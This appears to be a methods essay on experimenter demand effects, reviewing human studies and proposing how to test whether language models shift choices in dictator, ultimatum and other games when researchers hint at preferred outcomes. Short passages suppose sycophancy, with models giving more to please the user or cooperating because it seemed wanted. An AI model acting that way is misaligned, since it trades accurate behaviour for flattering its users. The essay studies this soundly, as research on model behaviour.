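Favour requests do not seem to work by making the researcher's aim clearer. After the tasks, de Quidt and colleagues asked participants whether the researchers wanted to find a high or a low choice. Averaged over the eleven tasks, the share who answered "high" was 42 percentage points greater after the weak positive signal than after the weak negative one. With strong signals the difference was 30 points, although choices moved more than four times as far as with weak ones.

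The contrast between beliefs and behavior is sharpest among second players in the trust game. After weak signals, 67% of those who read the positive version thought the researchers wanted a high choice, compared with 8% of those who read the negative version. After strong signals, the figures were 39% and 22%. Yet strong signals changed the amounts returned by 1.06 standard deviations, while weak signals changed them by 0.29.

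A favour request seems more likely to move people by giving them a reason to act than by making them more certain of what the researcher wants. A participant can believe the prediction "We expect that participants will give more" without feeling any duty to make it come true. "You will do us a favor" tells participants that someone will benefit if they comply, so they may help without treating the request as a clue to what the study is about. The belief question offered only two answers, so it could not detect greater certainty. But in the trust game, people who received the request were less likely to name the right direction, which greater certainty should not have caused. This remains an interpretation, because the belief question was crude and participants earned nothing for answering it carefully.

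Studies that tell participants the hypothesis without asking them to help confirm it fit this account. De Quidt and colleagues describe three such studies by Mummolo and Peterson, on support for free speech, partisan news and racial bias in hiring. In the hiring study, some participants read that the researchers expected applicants with white-sounding names to get more interviews, and others read the opposite prediction. Participants responded modestly to this kind of information in all three studies. They may also struggle to act on a hypothesis about a difference between two groups, because a participant who sees only one version may not know which answer would confirm it.

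*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found that explicit cues changed what people believed the hypothesis was but did not change their behaviour. Its 2,254 participants completed a dictator game, a study built around a short moral dilemma, or an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. The dictator game result conflicts with the six-cent gap that de Quidt and colleagues found with weak signals. If about a third of the participants played the game, the sample was roughly as large as the 758 people in the earlier experiment, so a small sample is not an obvious explanation. The six-cent effect may depend on the wording or on who takes part.

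Less explicit pressure from a professional actor also failed to induce high or low contributions in an experiment by Bischoff and Frank, which Winichakul and colleagues mention.

Vesterlund (2018), in *Experimenter Demand Effects*, knew of no case in which demand had changed the qualitative conclusion of a study. De Quidt and colleagues also judged the likely impact limited in their 2026 review, and they recommend estimating bounds on it where good design leaves doubts. These reviewers are partly judging their own work, since de Quidt helped to devise the signals and Vesterlund and Wilson helped to run the study with opposite favours. Their judgement also applies to a field in which researchers already take precautions. The same three economists surveyed published experiments and found that the vast majority hid the hypothesis, for example by using abstract wording or showing each participant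 only one condition, and had people make anonymous choices for real money.

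## How must the test change when the participant is a language model?

A person who reads "You will do us a favor if you give more" learns that the researchers would like a large gift, but she can refuse the favour because the rules let her give any amount. A language model receives the rules and the request in the same text, and its post-training rewarded it for doing what such text asks. When a user writes "it would help me if you kept this short", that is an instruction, and a model that treated it as optional would be a poor assistant. The model may therefore treat the favour as part of the task.

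If the model treats the request as a new rule, the extra sentence has changed the game, and the bounds no longer apply. A gift of 80 dollars would then show that the model can follow a request, but it would be little evidence of whether a faint hint in the ordinary instructions produced the original gift of 50 dollars.

### From a hint to an order

The table gives five wordings for a dictator game with 100 dollars, from least to most direct. The "expect" and "favor" sentences are adapted from de Quidt and colleagues. For the negative version, "less" replaces "more", and "self-interest" replaces "generosity" in the hint.

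| Positive wording | What it tells the model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "We are studying generosity." | The topic, with a direction only implied | Hint |
| "We expect that participants who see these instructions will give more to the other player than they normally would." | A prediction | Weak signal |
| "We hope that participants who see these instructions will give more to the other player than they normally would." | A wish, with no request | Between weak and strong |
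| "You will do us a favor if you give more to the other player than you normally would." | A request that leaves the choice open | Strong signal |
| "Give more to the other player than you normally would." | An order | Explicit instruction |

A hint in this test should describe the study without mentioning the other player. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Brañas-Garza in which the words "Note that he relies on you" made people more generous, and they treat this as a demand effect. But those words also describe the recipient's situation, so a player who didn't care about the researcher's wishes might still give more.

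The wordings become more direct down the table, but their effects may not grow in the same order. Among people, weak signals changed beliefs about the researcher's aims more than strong signals did, yet changed choices less. A model could respond differently from people. Unlike "We hope," which only expresses a wish, "We expect" describes what participants usually do after reading the instructions, and that may be especially informative to a system that learned to predict text.

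One way to tell a wish from an instruction is to ask whether a participant who ignores the sentence has still done the task. A gift of 50 dollars is a complete answer after "we expect" or "we hope", but a mistake after "Give more". The favour request is harder to classify. A person who gives 50 dollars has declined to help but has broken no rule, whereas a model has probably received thousands of polite requests that its users meant as instructions.

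Researchers can settle this for each model by comparing its responses to the favour and the order. If a model gives 90 dollars after both, the favour works as an order for that model, and its results belong with those for explicit instructions. If it gives 58 dollars after the favour and 90 after the order, it distinguishes between them. The order is therefore a useful comparison, although it is not a demand signal.

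The phrase "than you normally would" also needs checking. A person has some idea of what she normally gives, but a model at the start of a new conversation has no earlier gifts to compare with. It may take "normally" to mean what people give, what models give or an even split. Keeping the phrase makes the results comparable with those from people, but some versions of the prompt should ask for "a larger amount" instead.

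### When correct bounds are no use

Suppose a model gives 50 dollars with no signal. It gives 46 and 54 after the negative and positive "expect" sentences, 20 and 80 after the two favour requests, and 0 and 100 after the two orders. If its natural gift is 50, all three ranges contain it. The range from 0 to 100 would contain any natural gift, because the game allows no gift below 0 or above 100.

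Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the model is naturally more generous than people, who give about 28% on average. She can say that it is if her range is 46 to 54, because all of it is above 28. The favour request gives a range of 20 to 80, which is correct but includes 28, so it doesn't answer her question.

She also cannot treat the 60-dollar gap as a measure of how much the ordinary instructions distorted the gift. The gap could be that wide because the model is very responsive to anything it learns about her wishes, or because the request replaced the task.

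The obvious remedy is a weaker signal, but it must still outweigh whatever the participant has already inferred about the researcher's wishes from the ordinary instructions. A model may have inferred a lot if the game is famous.

### Games that models recognise

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulations, from 350 papers, in which language models act as members of a group. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements, two of which concern demand effects. "Unawareness" requires that models cannot tell what the experiment is testing, and "Minimal-Control" requires that the prompt does not push them towards the result.

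To test awareness, the researchers gave the original instructions to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked each to infer what the simulation was about and what outcome to expect. To be counted as recognising a simulation, a model had to name the phenomenon and explain how it works. Three models judged the answers. On average, the six models recognised 65.2% of the simulations. The rate was about 95% for studies of dividing money, which include the dictator and ultimatum games, and about 91% for public goods games. At least half the models recognised every money-dividing study that the researchers could assess.

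A model that can name a game when asked may not use that knowledge when it plays, but some evidence suggests that the knowledge can matter. In one simulation, models decided whether to be friends or enemies, and their written reasoning often cited a psychological theory under which the enemy of an enemy should be a friend. Their relationships fitted the theory 60.7% of the time. When the researchers hid the relationships and had the models infer them from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. The redesign also gave the models personalities, but a test of the separate changes linked a fall of 26 points to the steps that concealed the theory.

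*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) offers similar evidence. In 41,904 trials based on seven classic psychology experiments, some of the known human effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. But knowing that a model recognizes an experiment isn't enough to predict which way its guess about the researcher's wishes will push its choices. A model that identifies the dictator game might infer that the researcher hopes to see human-like giving, textbook selfishness or reassuring fairness.

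Recognition may be becoming more common. An earlier review of 39 papers in *The PIMMUR Principles*, using older models such as GPT-4o, found a recognition rate of 50.8%. The paper attributes the rise since then to more capable models, but the two reviews covered different sets of studies, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

Many prompts also contain open pressure. The six models flagged an average of 50.6% of the prompts for unnecessary steering. This figure is much less certain than the one for recognition. GPT-5.6-Terra flagged about 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 27%, and agreement with human judges on 33 simulations was only moderate. The models often flagged assigned personality traits that the human judges considered a legitimate part of the design. These results support the claim that steering is common better than they support an exact rate.

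By the paper's criterion, a sentence is steering if the experiment could still run without it but would probably lose its result. Most of the wordings in the table meet that criterion. Steering is harmless in a demand test because the no-signal condition shows what happens without those wordings.

Two of the paper's reproductions come close to a two-sided test, but they used explicit instructions. In one, models passed a message along a chain and were told to retell it "as accurately as possible", "as inaccurately as possible", or with no instruction about accuracy. With no such instruction, the message lost its meaning faster than when models were told to be accurate. Its decline did not differ significantly from the decline when they were told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079), though this doesn't prove that the two were equal. Testing only the two opposite instructions would not have shown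 how close the models' ordinary behaviour was to their behaviour when told to be inaccurate.

A weak signal may therefore not outweigh what a model already infers from recognizing the experiment, while a model may simply obey a strong one as an instruction. Nobody knows in advance which wordings will work for a given model, or whether any will, which is a good reason to run all five instead of choosing one.

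### The conditions

A full test needs every wording in both directions and a condition with no signal. It also needs a neutral sentence, because adding any sentence to a prompt may change the answer. A neutral match for the weak signal is "We expect that participants who see these instructions will finish reading all of them before they write their answer", which is also 19 words long but expresses no view about the gift. A neutral match for the strong signal is "You will do us a favor if you read all of these instructions before you write your answer", which has 18 words, like the original, and still asks for a favour.

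Suppose a model gives an average of 50 dollars with no signal, 60 after the negative signal and 70 after the positive one. Both signals raised the gift, so the no-signal average lies outside the range between them. If the neutral sentence also raises the gift to 60, the cause is probably the added text or the talk of expectations. If the neutral sentence leaves it at 50, the mention of giving is a more likely cause. In either case, the researcher should not treat 60 and 70 as bounds on what the model gives without a signal.

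*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) provides a precedent for this kind of control. Fifteen models first chose between two written responses. The researchers then either told a model that it had chosen the other response, reminded it of its actual choice and urged it to reconsider, or only reminded it of its actual choice. The last condition kept the extra turn of conversation but removed the pressure. The researchers also randomised the order of the responses so that a preference for a position would not be mistaken for a preference for a response.

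### Many wordings, not only many runs

*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methods guide, warns that order, word choice, punctuation and capitalisation may affect a model's output. *The PIMMUR Principles* gives an example from a simulation of fake news. Instructing models to favour information that fit their existing beliefs raised the share that believed the news by 23.3 percentage points, but by only 16.1 points after the researchers rephrased the prompts.

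Running one prompt a thousand times does not solve this. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of average gifts between paraphrases and σ_w the standard deviation between runs of the same paraphrase. With K paraphrases and n runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

SE = √(σ_b² / K + σ_w² / (K · n))

Suppose σ_b is $4 and σ_w is $1.40. A thousand runs of one prompt give a standard error of $4, while twenty paraphrases with fifty runs each give $0.90. A researcher with only one prompt can't estimate σ_b, so she would calculate a standard error of about $0.04 from the spread of her runs.

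Each paraphrase of the game should appear in every condition, so that the researcher compares the same text with and without the signal. The signals need paraphrases too, because the article by de Quidt and colleagues is probably in many models' training data, and a model might recognise their favour sentence as a test of demand.

The paraphrases should also vary details that could suggest an answer. Wang and colleagues' dictator prompt included an example of a player who keeps 60 dollars and gives 40. When the researchers removed an example from their budgeting task about sharing with another person, the consistency of three of the four models changed significantly. Their public goods prompt described the shared project as water cleaning, a worthy cause that might itself encourage generosity. Some versions should change the example or leave it out, and all should describe the game plainly.

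A model may recognize a standard game from its training data, so the researcher should run one set of prompts that names the game and another that disguises it, perhaps with an unusual sum and no familiar labels. If the demand signals change the model's responses much more in the disguised version, its responses in the standard game may depend on what it learned about that game in training.

### The format of the answer

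Wang and colleagues found that listing the options changed 55% of the game decisions they tested, while adding personas, such as "a helpful male assistant" or a mathematician, changed 35.7%. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.084), but answer format deserves as much care as persona.

Part of the format effect may be mechanical. The list for the ultimatum game ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five, so it did not include the one-dollar threshold that GPT-4o had chosen in every open-ended run. GPT-4o therefore had to change its answer, whatever it inferred about the researchers' purpose.

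In the budgeting tasks, the list of options also made the smaller models' choices less consistent. On an index where 1 means perfectly consistent, Llama's score for decisions about risk fell from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen's from 0.980 to 0.902, while GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's did not change significantly. However, the question also changed, from "What is your allocation?" in the open-ended prompt to "Which is the best?" in the version with options. The new question implies that there is a correct answer, so the wording may have caused part of the drop. The game prompts used the same question in both formats, so they give a cleaner comparison.

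Wang and colleagues recommend open-ended answers wherever the task allows them, and a demand test should follow that advice. A second version with listed options would show whether the shift depends on the answer format. The options should appear in random order. The original lists always began with zero, so a model that favours early options would look selfish.

It isn't yet clear whether people react to the answer format as the models did. In July 2026 Wang and colleagues registered an experiment that would have 100 people give open-ended answers and another 100 choose from the listed options in the same games. If people's choices differ between the formats as much as the models' did, the effect will look less peculiar to language models.

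### Fresh conversations and the two kinds of message

Each run should begin a new conversation. A model that has already seen a request to give less can easily infer why a request to give more comes next, and it may also keep its answer consistent with its earlier one. De Quidt and colleagues had some people play twice to find those who defied the signals, but the players remembered their first choice. A researcher can give a model the same paraphrase with and without a signal in separate conversations, so neither answer affects the other.

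Asking for many decisions in one prompt can make a model's choices less consistent, so it is not a good substitute for asking for them separately. When Wang and colleagues asked for 25 budgeting decisions at once, Llama's consistency in sharing tasks fell from 0.968 to 0.756.

The researcher must also decide where to put the signal. Most commercial models accept a system message, which sets general rules and background, and a user message, which contains the specific request. Developers train models to treat the two differently, so the same wish may carry more authority in the system message and read more like a personal preference in the user message. A test should try both places. If "we hope" shifts a model's choice by 5 dollars in the user message and 40 in the system message, the model is probably treating the wish in the system message more like an instruction.

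The system message can put pressure on the model before a researcher adds any demand signal. In their games, Wang and colleagues used the system message "You are a helpful assistant", which might encourage a model to help the other player or the researcher. In the system messages for their budgeting tasks, they told the model to maximise its payoff when the task was about risk, but asked for the solutions "that you like most" when it was about sharing. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that even one sentence of persona can erase, weaken or reverse an effect. A demand test should therefore leave out payoff instructions and personas, and run some conversations with an empty system message.

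Wang and colleagues also recommend using the provider's default temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and a fixed random seed, which makes a run easier to repeat. When running the same prompt repeatedly, the researcher should use a published list of different seeds, since the model may give much the same answer each time with a single seed.

Some runs will end without a usable answer. Wang and colleagues discarded such answers and continued until they had 100 valid ones, but they recommend reporting the share that failed. A demand test should report this share separately for each signal, because a model might refuse a selfish request more often than a generous one. Suppose 10 of 100 runs after the negative signal fail and the other 90 average 40 dollars. The true average would be 36 dollars if the model had given nothing in every failed run, and 46 if it had given all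 100 dollars each time.

The main design is large but cheap. Ten signals and two neutral sentences, each in two places, make 24 conditions, and the no-signal condition makes 25. With twenty paraphrases per condition and ten runs of each paraphrase, the test takes 5,000 conversations per model. If each prompt has about 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the input comes to about a million tokens. Wang and colleagues give a price of $2.50 for that much input to GPT-4o, not including the cost of the answers.

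### Checking what the model thinks the researcher wants

A model that gives 50 dollars after every signal may be ignoring the researcher's wishes, or it may have failed to recognize them. To tell which, the researcher needs to ask the model what it thinks she hopes to find. The two-answer question that de Quidt and colleagues asked people did not include "neither" as an option. A better question for a model would include "larger gifts", "smaller gifts", "no preference" and "cannot tell" as possible answers, listed in random order.

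This question should be asked in a separate conversation with the same prompt. Asking it before the choice draws attention to the researcher's wishes and acts as a further signal. If it is asked afterwards, the model's gift is already in the conversation, and the model may state a belief that fits it. Asking separately would double the number of conversations to 10,000.

If a model correctly identifies in nearly every run whether the researcher wants larger or smaller gifts, but its gifts do not change, she has good evidence that recognizing her wishes does not affect how much it gives in this game. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found this pattern in people. If the model can't identify which she wants, unchanged gifts show only that the signal failed to convey her wishes.

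The same question is useful in the no-signal condition, where the answers suggest the direction of latent demand. If a model replies "larger gifts" in 80% of runs and "smaller gifts" in 5%, the ordinary instructions probably encourage generosity. This evidence is not conclusive, because the answer may reflect a view that the model formed only when asked and that did not affect its choice.

### Why standard deviations mislead

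Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier still with a model, because its answers may hardly vary and a small shift can then look enormous. Suppose that 98 of 100 runs give 50 dollars and two give 40. The average is 49.80 dollars, and the standard deviation is

√(0.98 × 0.2² + 0.02 × 9.8²) = 1.4

A signal that raises the average gift by 5 dollars then moves the model by 3.6 standard deviations. Suppose, for illustration, that people's gifts have a standard deviation of 25 dollars, which is plausible. The same 5-dollar increase is 0.2 standard deviations for them, so the model would seem eighteen times as responsive as people, although both gave 5 dollars more. If the model had given exactly 50 in all 100 runs, its standard deviation would be zero and the calculation would be impossible.

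Real models differ enough for this to matter. Wang and colleagues averaged the standard deviation of each model's choices across five game decisions, as a share of the range of possible answers. The table shows how large a shift of 5% of the range, or 5 dollars out of 100, would look at each of these values.

| Participant | Standard deviation as a share of the range | Shift of 5% of the range, in standard deviations |
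|---|---|---|
| People | 0.231 | 0.22 |
| Llama | 0.218 | 0.23 |
| Qwen | 0.110 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek | 0.030 | 1.67 |

DeepSeek would appear nearly eight times as responsive as people only because its answers vary less.

The researcher can also change the standard deviation by adjusting the temperature. A model assigns a score z to each possible next token and chooses token i with probability

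p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Treat "50" and "40" as the only two possible tokens. At T = 1, a split of 98 to 2 means that 50 is 49 times as likely as 40. At T = 0.5, it is 49² or 2,401 times as likely, and the standard deviation falls from 1.4 dollars to about 0.2. A 5-dollar shift would then be about 25 standard deviations instead of 3.6.

Researchers should therefore report results both in the units of the game and as a share of the possible range, for example "5 dollars, or 5% of the range". For a choice between cooperating and defecting, they can report the difference in percentage points. In the dictator game, the results from people were 6% of the range for weak signals and 18% for strong ones, which researchers can compare directly with a model's results.

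A report should also give the full set of answers alongside the average, because different responses to the signal can produce the same average. A rise from 50 to 55 dollars could mean that the signal raised every answer to 55. It could also mean that the model still gave 50 in nine runs out of ten and gave everything in the tenth, as if the signal were an order to give as much as possible.

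## How far do models move in cooperation and fairness games?

A limited search found no published study in which researchers told language models which choice they hoped for in a dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods game, or in a prisoner's dilemma, and then measured how far the models' choices moved. The search did not look separately at public goods games or the prisoner's dilemma, so such a study may exist. Researchers have changed the prompts for these games in many other ways, such as assigning models selfish or generous characters, changing who the other player is, disguising the game and rewording the instructions. Some of these changes moved choices across almost the whole range of possible answers, but the results don't show how far a researcher's wish would move them.

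### Playing a selfish or a fair character

An assigned character is very different from a demand signal, because playing the character is part of the task. Phelps (2025) assigned GPT-3.5 roles such as a ruthless equities trader and a selfless philanthropist in the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and predicted that it would play accordingly. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open-source models characters with different levels of selfishness, using profiles based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how readily people pursue their own interests at others' expense.

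In this ultimatum game, the first player could split 40 euros equally or keep 32 and offer 8. The second player always received the 8-euro offer and could accept or reject it. Each model made 1,000 choices per profile in each role, at each of two temperatures.

| Level | Character described in the prompt | Fair offers | Unfair offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain | 91% | 69% |
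| 2 | Occasionally self-interested, but cautious about harming others | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | Balances self-interest with the interests of others | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | Tends to put personal gain first | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | Ruthlessly pursues own interests | 17% | 75% |

The acceptance rate at level 2 follows from the other four rates and the overall average of 80%.

The models' share of fair offers fell by 74 percentage points between the first and last levels of described selfishness. Among people grouped by a questionnaire on the same trait, the share fell by 56 points between the least and most selfish groups. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that models overshoot the human pattern, but a steeper fall is not surprising, because the models were following a description of someone else's character while the people were reporting on their own.

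Individual models also switched more abruptly than the averages suggest. At the two most selfish levels, 12 of the 17 models made the selfish offer more than 99% of the time. Since 17% of all offers at level 5 were fair, the other five models must still have made fair offers in about 55% of runs. In a smaller check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 made only fair offers at levels 1 and 2 and none at levels 3, 4 and 5, even though level 3 describes someone who weighs both sides rather than someone ruthless.

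The 74-point gap is a response to explicit instructions, not a demand effect. It shows that these models can identify the selfish option and will choose it when instructed, so their fair offers are not due to misunderstanding the game.

### Why acceptance hardly changed

The same profiles changed the second player's choices much less. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality has little influence when the payoffs are explicit. The second player only has to compare 8 euros with nothing, while the first player has to guess what the other will do. If the second player accepts the unfair offer with probability q, that offer earns the first player 32q euros on average. An equal split earns 20 euros, assuming nobody rejects it, so the unfair offer pays more only if q is above 62.5%.

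Many models do not seem to respond much to the risk of rejection. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) tested ten models, and only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer.

A simpler explanation is that the profiles didn't make clear whether the second player should accept a low offer. A fair-minded character might accept 8 euros to cooperate or reject them to punish an unfair split. A ruthless character might take the money, but the level 5 profile also says the character may enjoy the suffering of others, and rejecting the offer costs the other player 32 euros. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that acceptance falls at the most selfish levels because safety training resists extreme selfishness. Spite would explain the drop at level 5 at least as well, since accepting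 8 euros harms nobody.

Second players did respond when the prompt spelled out what each character would do. In a further test with five models, Ferraz and colleagues described the level 1 character as feeling compelled to answer unfair treatment even at a cost, and the level 5 character as seeing no value in costly punishment. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to 0.46. However, the new prompts for second players also included the sentence "This is your only opportunity to punish their greedy behavior". This encourages rejection whatever the character, so the test shows that a prompt can change second players' decisions, but not which part of the prompt changed them.

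Some models also had little room to move. Five of the 17 accepted the offer in every run at every level. Suppose that a model accepts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is its overall leaning towards accepting. If x is 0, the model accepts half the time, and a signal that lowers x by 1 reduces acceptance to 27%. If x is 5, the same signal reduces acceptance only from 99.3% to 98.2%, which a researcher could easily miss. A demand test should therefore ask for the smallest offer that the model would accept, or include offers at several levels, so that some of them fall where the model is close to undecided.

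Other studies suggest that second players are sometimes easier to influence. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) gave its models characters built from 21 behavioural indicators, which improved the match with human play mainly for the second player, whereas Ferraz and colleagues found the larger response in the first. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate, but a larger model's choices depended on the players' gendered titles. Among people, de Quidt and colleagues' strong favour requests shifted behaviour in both roles by similar amounts. The flat acceptance rates therefore don't show that second players would ignore a researcher's wish.

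The profiles did change how the models explained their choices, even in the second player's role. Across the five levels, the share of justifications that used the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and the share that used "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Ferraz and colleagues infer that the models processed the profile and reasoned accordingly, but that something in their training constrained the choice. However, the prompt asked for the decision first and the justification afterwards, so unless a model reasons before it answers, its explanation can't have influenced its choice. Similarly, in a demand test, a model that mentions the researcher's hopes in its explanation has not necessarily acted on them.

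### A prompt that states the purpose of the study

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) assigned models a different kind of profile, based on social value orientation, which measures how much weight a person gives to someone else's income relative to their own. They took scores from people who had played a centipede game and had eight models play the same game in line with each score.

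In a centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. Here the pot started at 40 units and grew by 40 each turn, for up to six turns. A player who ended the game took three quarters of the pot and left the rest to the other. The first player could take 30 units immediately and leave 10. If she passed, the second player could take 60 and leave her with 20, but if he passed too, she could take 90. If the last turn also ended in a pass, both players got nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

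The more weight the profile gave to the other player's income, the less likely the models were to end the game, except on the last turn of the version with the worthless ending. Passing there destroyed the pot, so a considerate player has good reason to stop. The profiles also brought the models closer to people, reducing the average error in predicting when people would end the game by 25% in that version and by 36% in the version with the equal ending.

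GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to human play in the version with the equal ending, yet it passed fewer than 23% of its attempts at the original experiment's comprehension test. It may have matched a profile of a considerate person to the more cooperative option without working out the payoffs. If so, a demand signal could also change its choices without any reasoning about the game, which is a reason to report comprehension alongside the size of the shift.

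One comparison in this study comes close to a direct test. Some prompts described the model as a participant and asked for its preferred action. Others made the aim of the analysis explicit by describing the model as an expert in predicting human decisions and asking what a participant would choose. Saponara and colleagues included the second kind because a model may fill in missing context differently in each condition. A similar problem arises in experiments with people when latent demand differs between two versions.

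When the models had no assigned profile, their choices depended more on which model was playing than on which prompt it received. This is weak evidence against a demand effect, because the second prompt stated the purpose of the study but not which result the researcher preferred. It also changed the task from making a choice to predicting one. A cleaner test would keep the model as a participant and add a demand signal.

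Saponara and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI may have corrected for sycophancy between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, which was released less than six months later. This could explain why, in the version with the equal ending, GPT-5.1 always passed while GPT-5.4 ended the game from the third turn onwards. They did not test this explanation, and a new model differs from its predecessor in many ways. Opposite demand signals would help to check it. If GPT-5.1 passed because cooperation seemed to be what the user wanted, it should respond more than GPT-5.4 to a sentence saying that the researchers hope players will end the game early.

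### Changing who asks and who receives

Changing a game's context is closer to a demand signal than assigning the model a character, because it alters what seems appropriate but leaves the choice open. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which models gave more in the dictator and ultimatum games after reading that a third party would observe their choices. The observer has no stated preference, but a model could infer that observers approve of generosity. The result is suggestive, although being observed pushes choices only toward generosity. The models could also have learned to associate being watched with behaving well, regardless of what the researcher wants.

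In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) varied the role that open-weight models had in a dictator game. The model was a player, read about "Player A" and then took that role, or advised Player A. The other player could reject the offer, but Player A then kept the whole pot, so rejection could not hurt Player A. Each model answered about 120 prompts. The table gives the researchers' regression estimates of the average share of the pot offered to the other player, for prompts that did not ask for a rationale.

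| Model | Adviser to Player A | First-person player | In the role of Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models advised Player A to give away almost nothing, but gave away about half when they played the role themselves. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference. These models may favour whoever they are helping, and Player A does best by keeping everything.

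The first-person version partly tests that reading. In the first-person prompt that Cook and colleagues print, the other player is the user, and the model chooses what share of the pot "to offer to me". If all the first-person prompts had this form, a larger gift was also a favour to the user. Llama 4 Maverick's results fit the idea that models try to please the user, since it gave 20% in this version and only 2% as Player A. But the Mistral models gave the user much less than they gave an unnamed Player B, so pleasing the user can't be the whole explanation for their behaviour.

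These differences are not demand effects either, because none of the three prompts states what the researchers want. Moving from adviser to player also changes whose money is at stake, whom the model is supposed to help and who is responsible for the choice. The results do suggest that a demand test should not make the user the recipient, because the model might then give more simply to benefit the user.

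Ordinary biographies had much less effect on most models than the graded profiles of Ferraz and colleagues. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 invented characters, such as a 54-year-old secretary in Georgia, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. Differences between the characters explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's gifts but less than 6% for each of the other six models. Moving the biography between the system message and the user message changed Gemma 3's average gift by 18.5% of the pot, and the other models' gifts by no more than 3%. The graded profiles state how selfish the character is, while a biography leaves the model to work out how a secretary would divide money. This may explain why the profiles moved most models and the biographies hardly did, though the two studies also used different games and models.

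### Disguising the dictator game

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as other situations. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth 100,000 dollars and can offer a bank-like buyer a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, with the discount in place of the gift. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount, although Scout gave away about 45% of the pot in the undisguised game. Other models also kept more of the money in the disguised versions, by varying amounts.

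The researchers concluded from the models' written reasoning that the disguise worked partly by making the models rely less on the academic literature. One of Phi 4's explanations in the undisguised game supports this. It justified a gift of 40% because offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted", but acceptance matters only in the ultimatum game. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore come from a mix-up between two famous games rather than from fairness or the researcher's wishes.

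But the disguise also changes the ethics of the situation. Someone who believes in sharing a windfall equally with a stranger has no reason to give half of a trading position to a financial institution. A model that follows a fairness norm and a model that only follows the researcher's implied wishes could therefore both give nothing in the currency version. Telling them apart would require testing both versions with opposite demand signals.

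Cook and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model dislikes unequal splits, and this estimate has the same weakness. Leaving aside random variation, they assume that a player who gives away a share p of the pot, up to half, values the outcome at

v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

where α is the strength of the player's dislike of keeping more than the other. Giving away a little more costs the player 1 for each unit of p but reduces the penalty by 2α, so the player gives half if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, the estimates of α run from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight models, and are about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick.

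Now add the pull of the researcher's wishes from the model by de Quidt and colleagues, and write it as d for each unit of p:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p) + d · p

The player now gives half if 2α + d is above 1. If α is 0.3 and d is 0.6, she gives half, though she would give nothing without the pull. A researcher who leaves d out of the formula will attribute the whole effect to a dislike of inequality and estimate α as 0.3 + 0.6/2, or 0.6. Any latent demand in the ordinary instructions therefore becomes part of the estimate. A large estimate of α describes how the model chose under that prompt, but it can't show that the model would choose the same way if the prompt gave no hint of what the researcher wanted.

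### Rewording the prisoner's dilemma

Changes to a prompt that seem to preserve its meaning can still change models' choices substantially. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They described the same strategic, payoff-maximising character in a plain paragraph, a bullet list or a table. They also varied the description of the game and the presentation of earlier rounds. They ran each condition 30 times. The table gives the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions of the prompt when two copies of a model played each other.

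| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the plain paragraph and in 23.0% with the bullet list. No researcher would have meant the bullets as a request to defect. The wording also differs slightly, however. The paragraph tells the model to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. The study also counted a response as defection if the program still couldn't read it after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would look less cooperative.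 These two details may have contributed a little to the 75-point gap, but neither seems likely to explain it.

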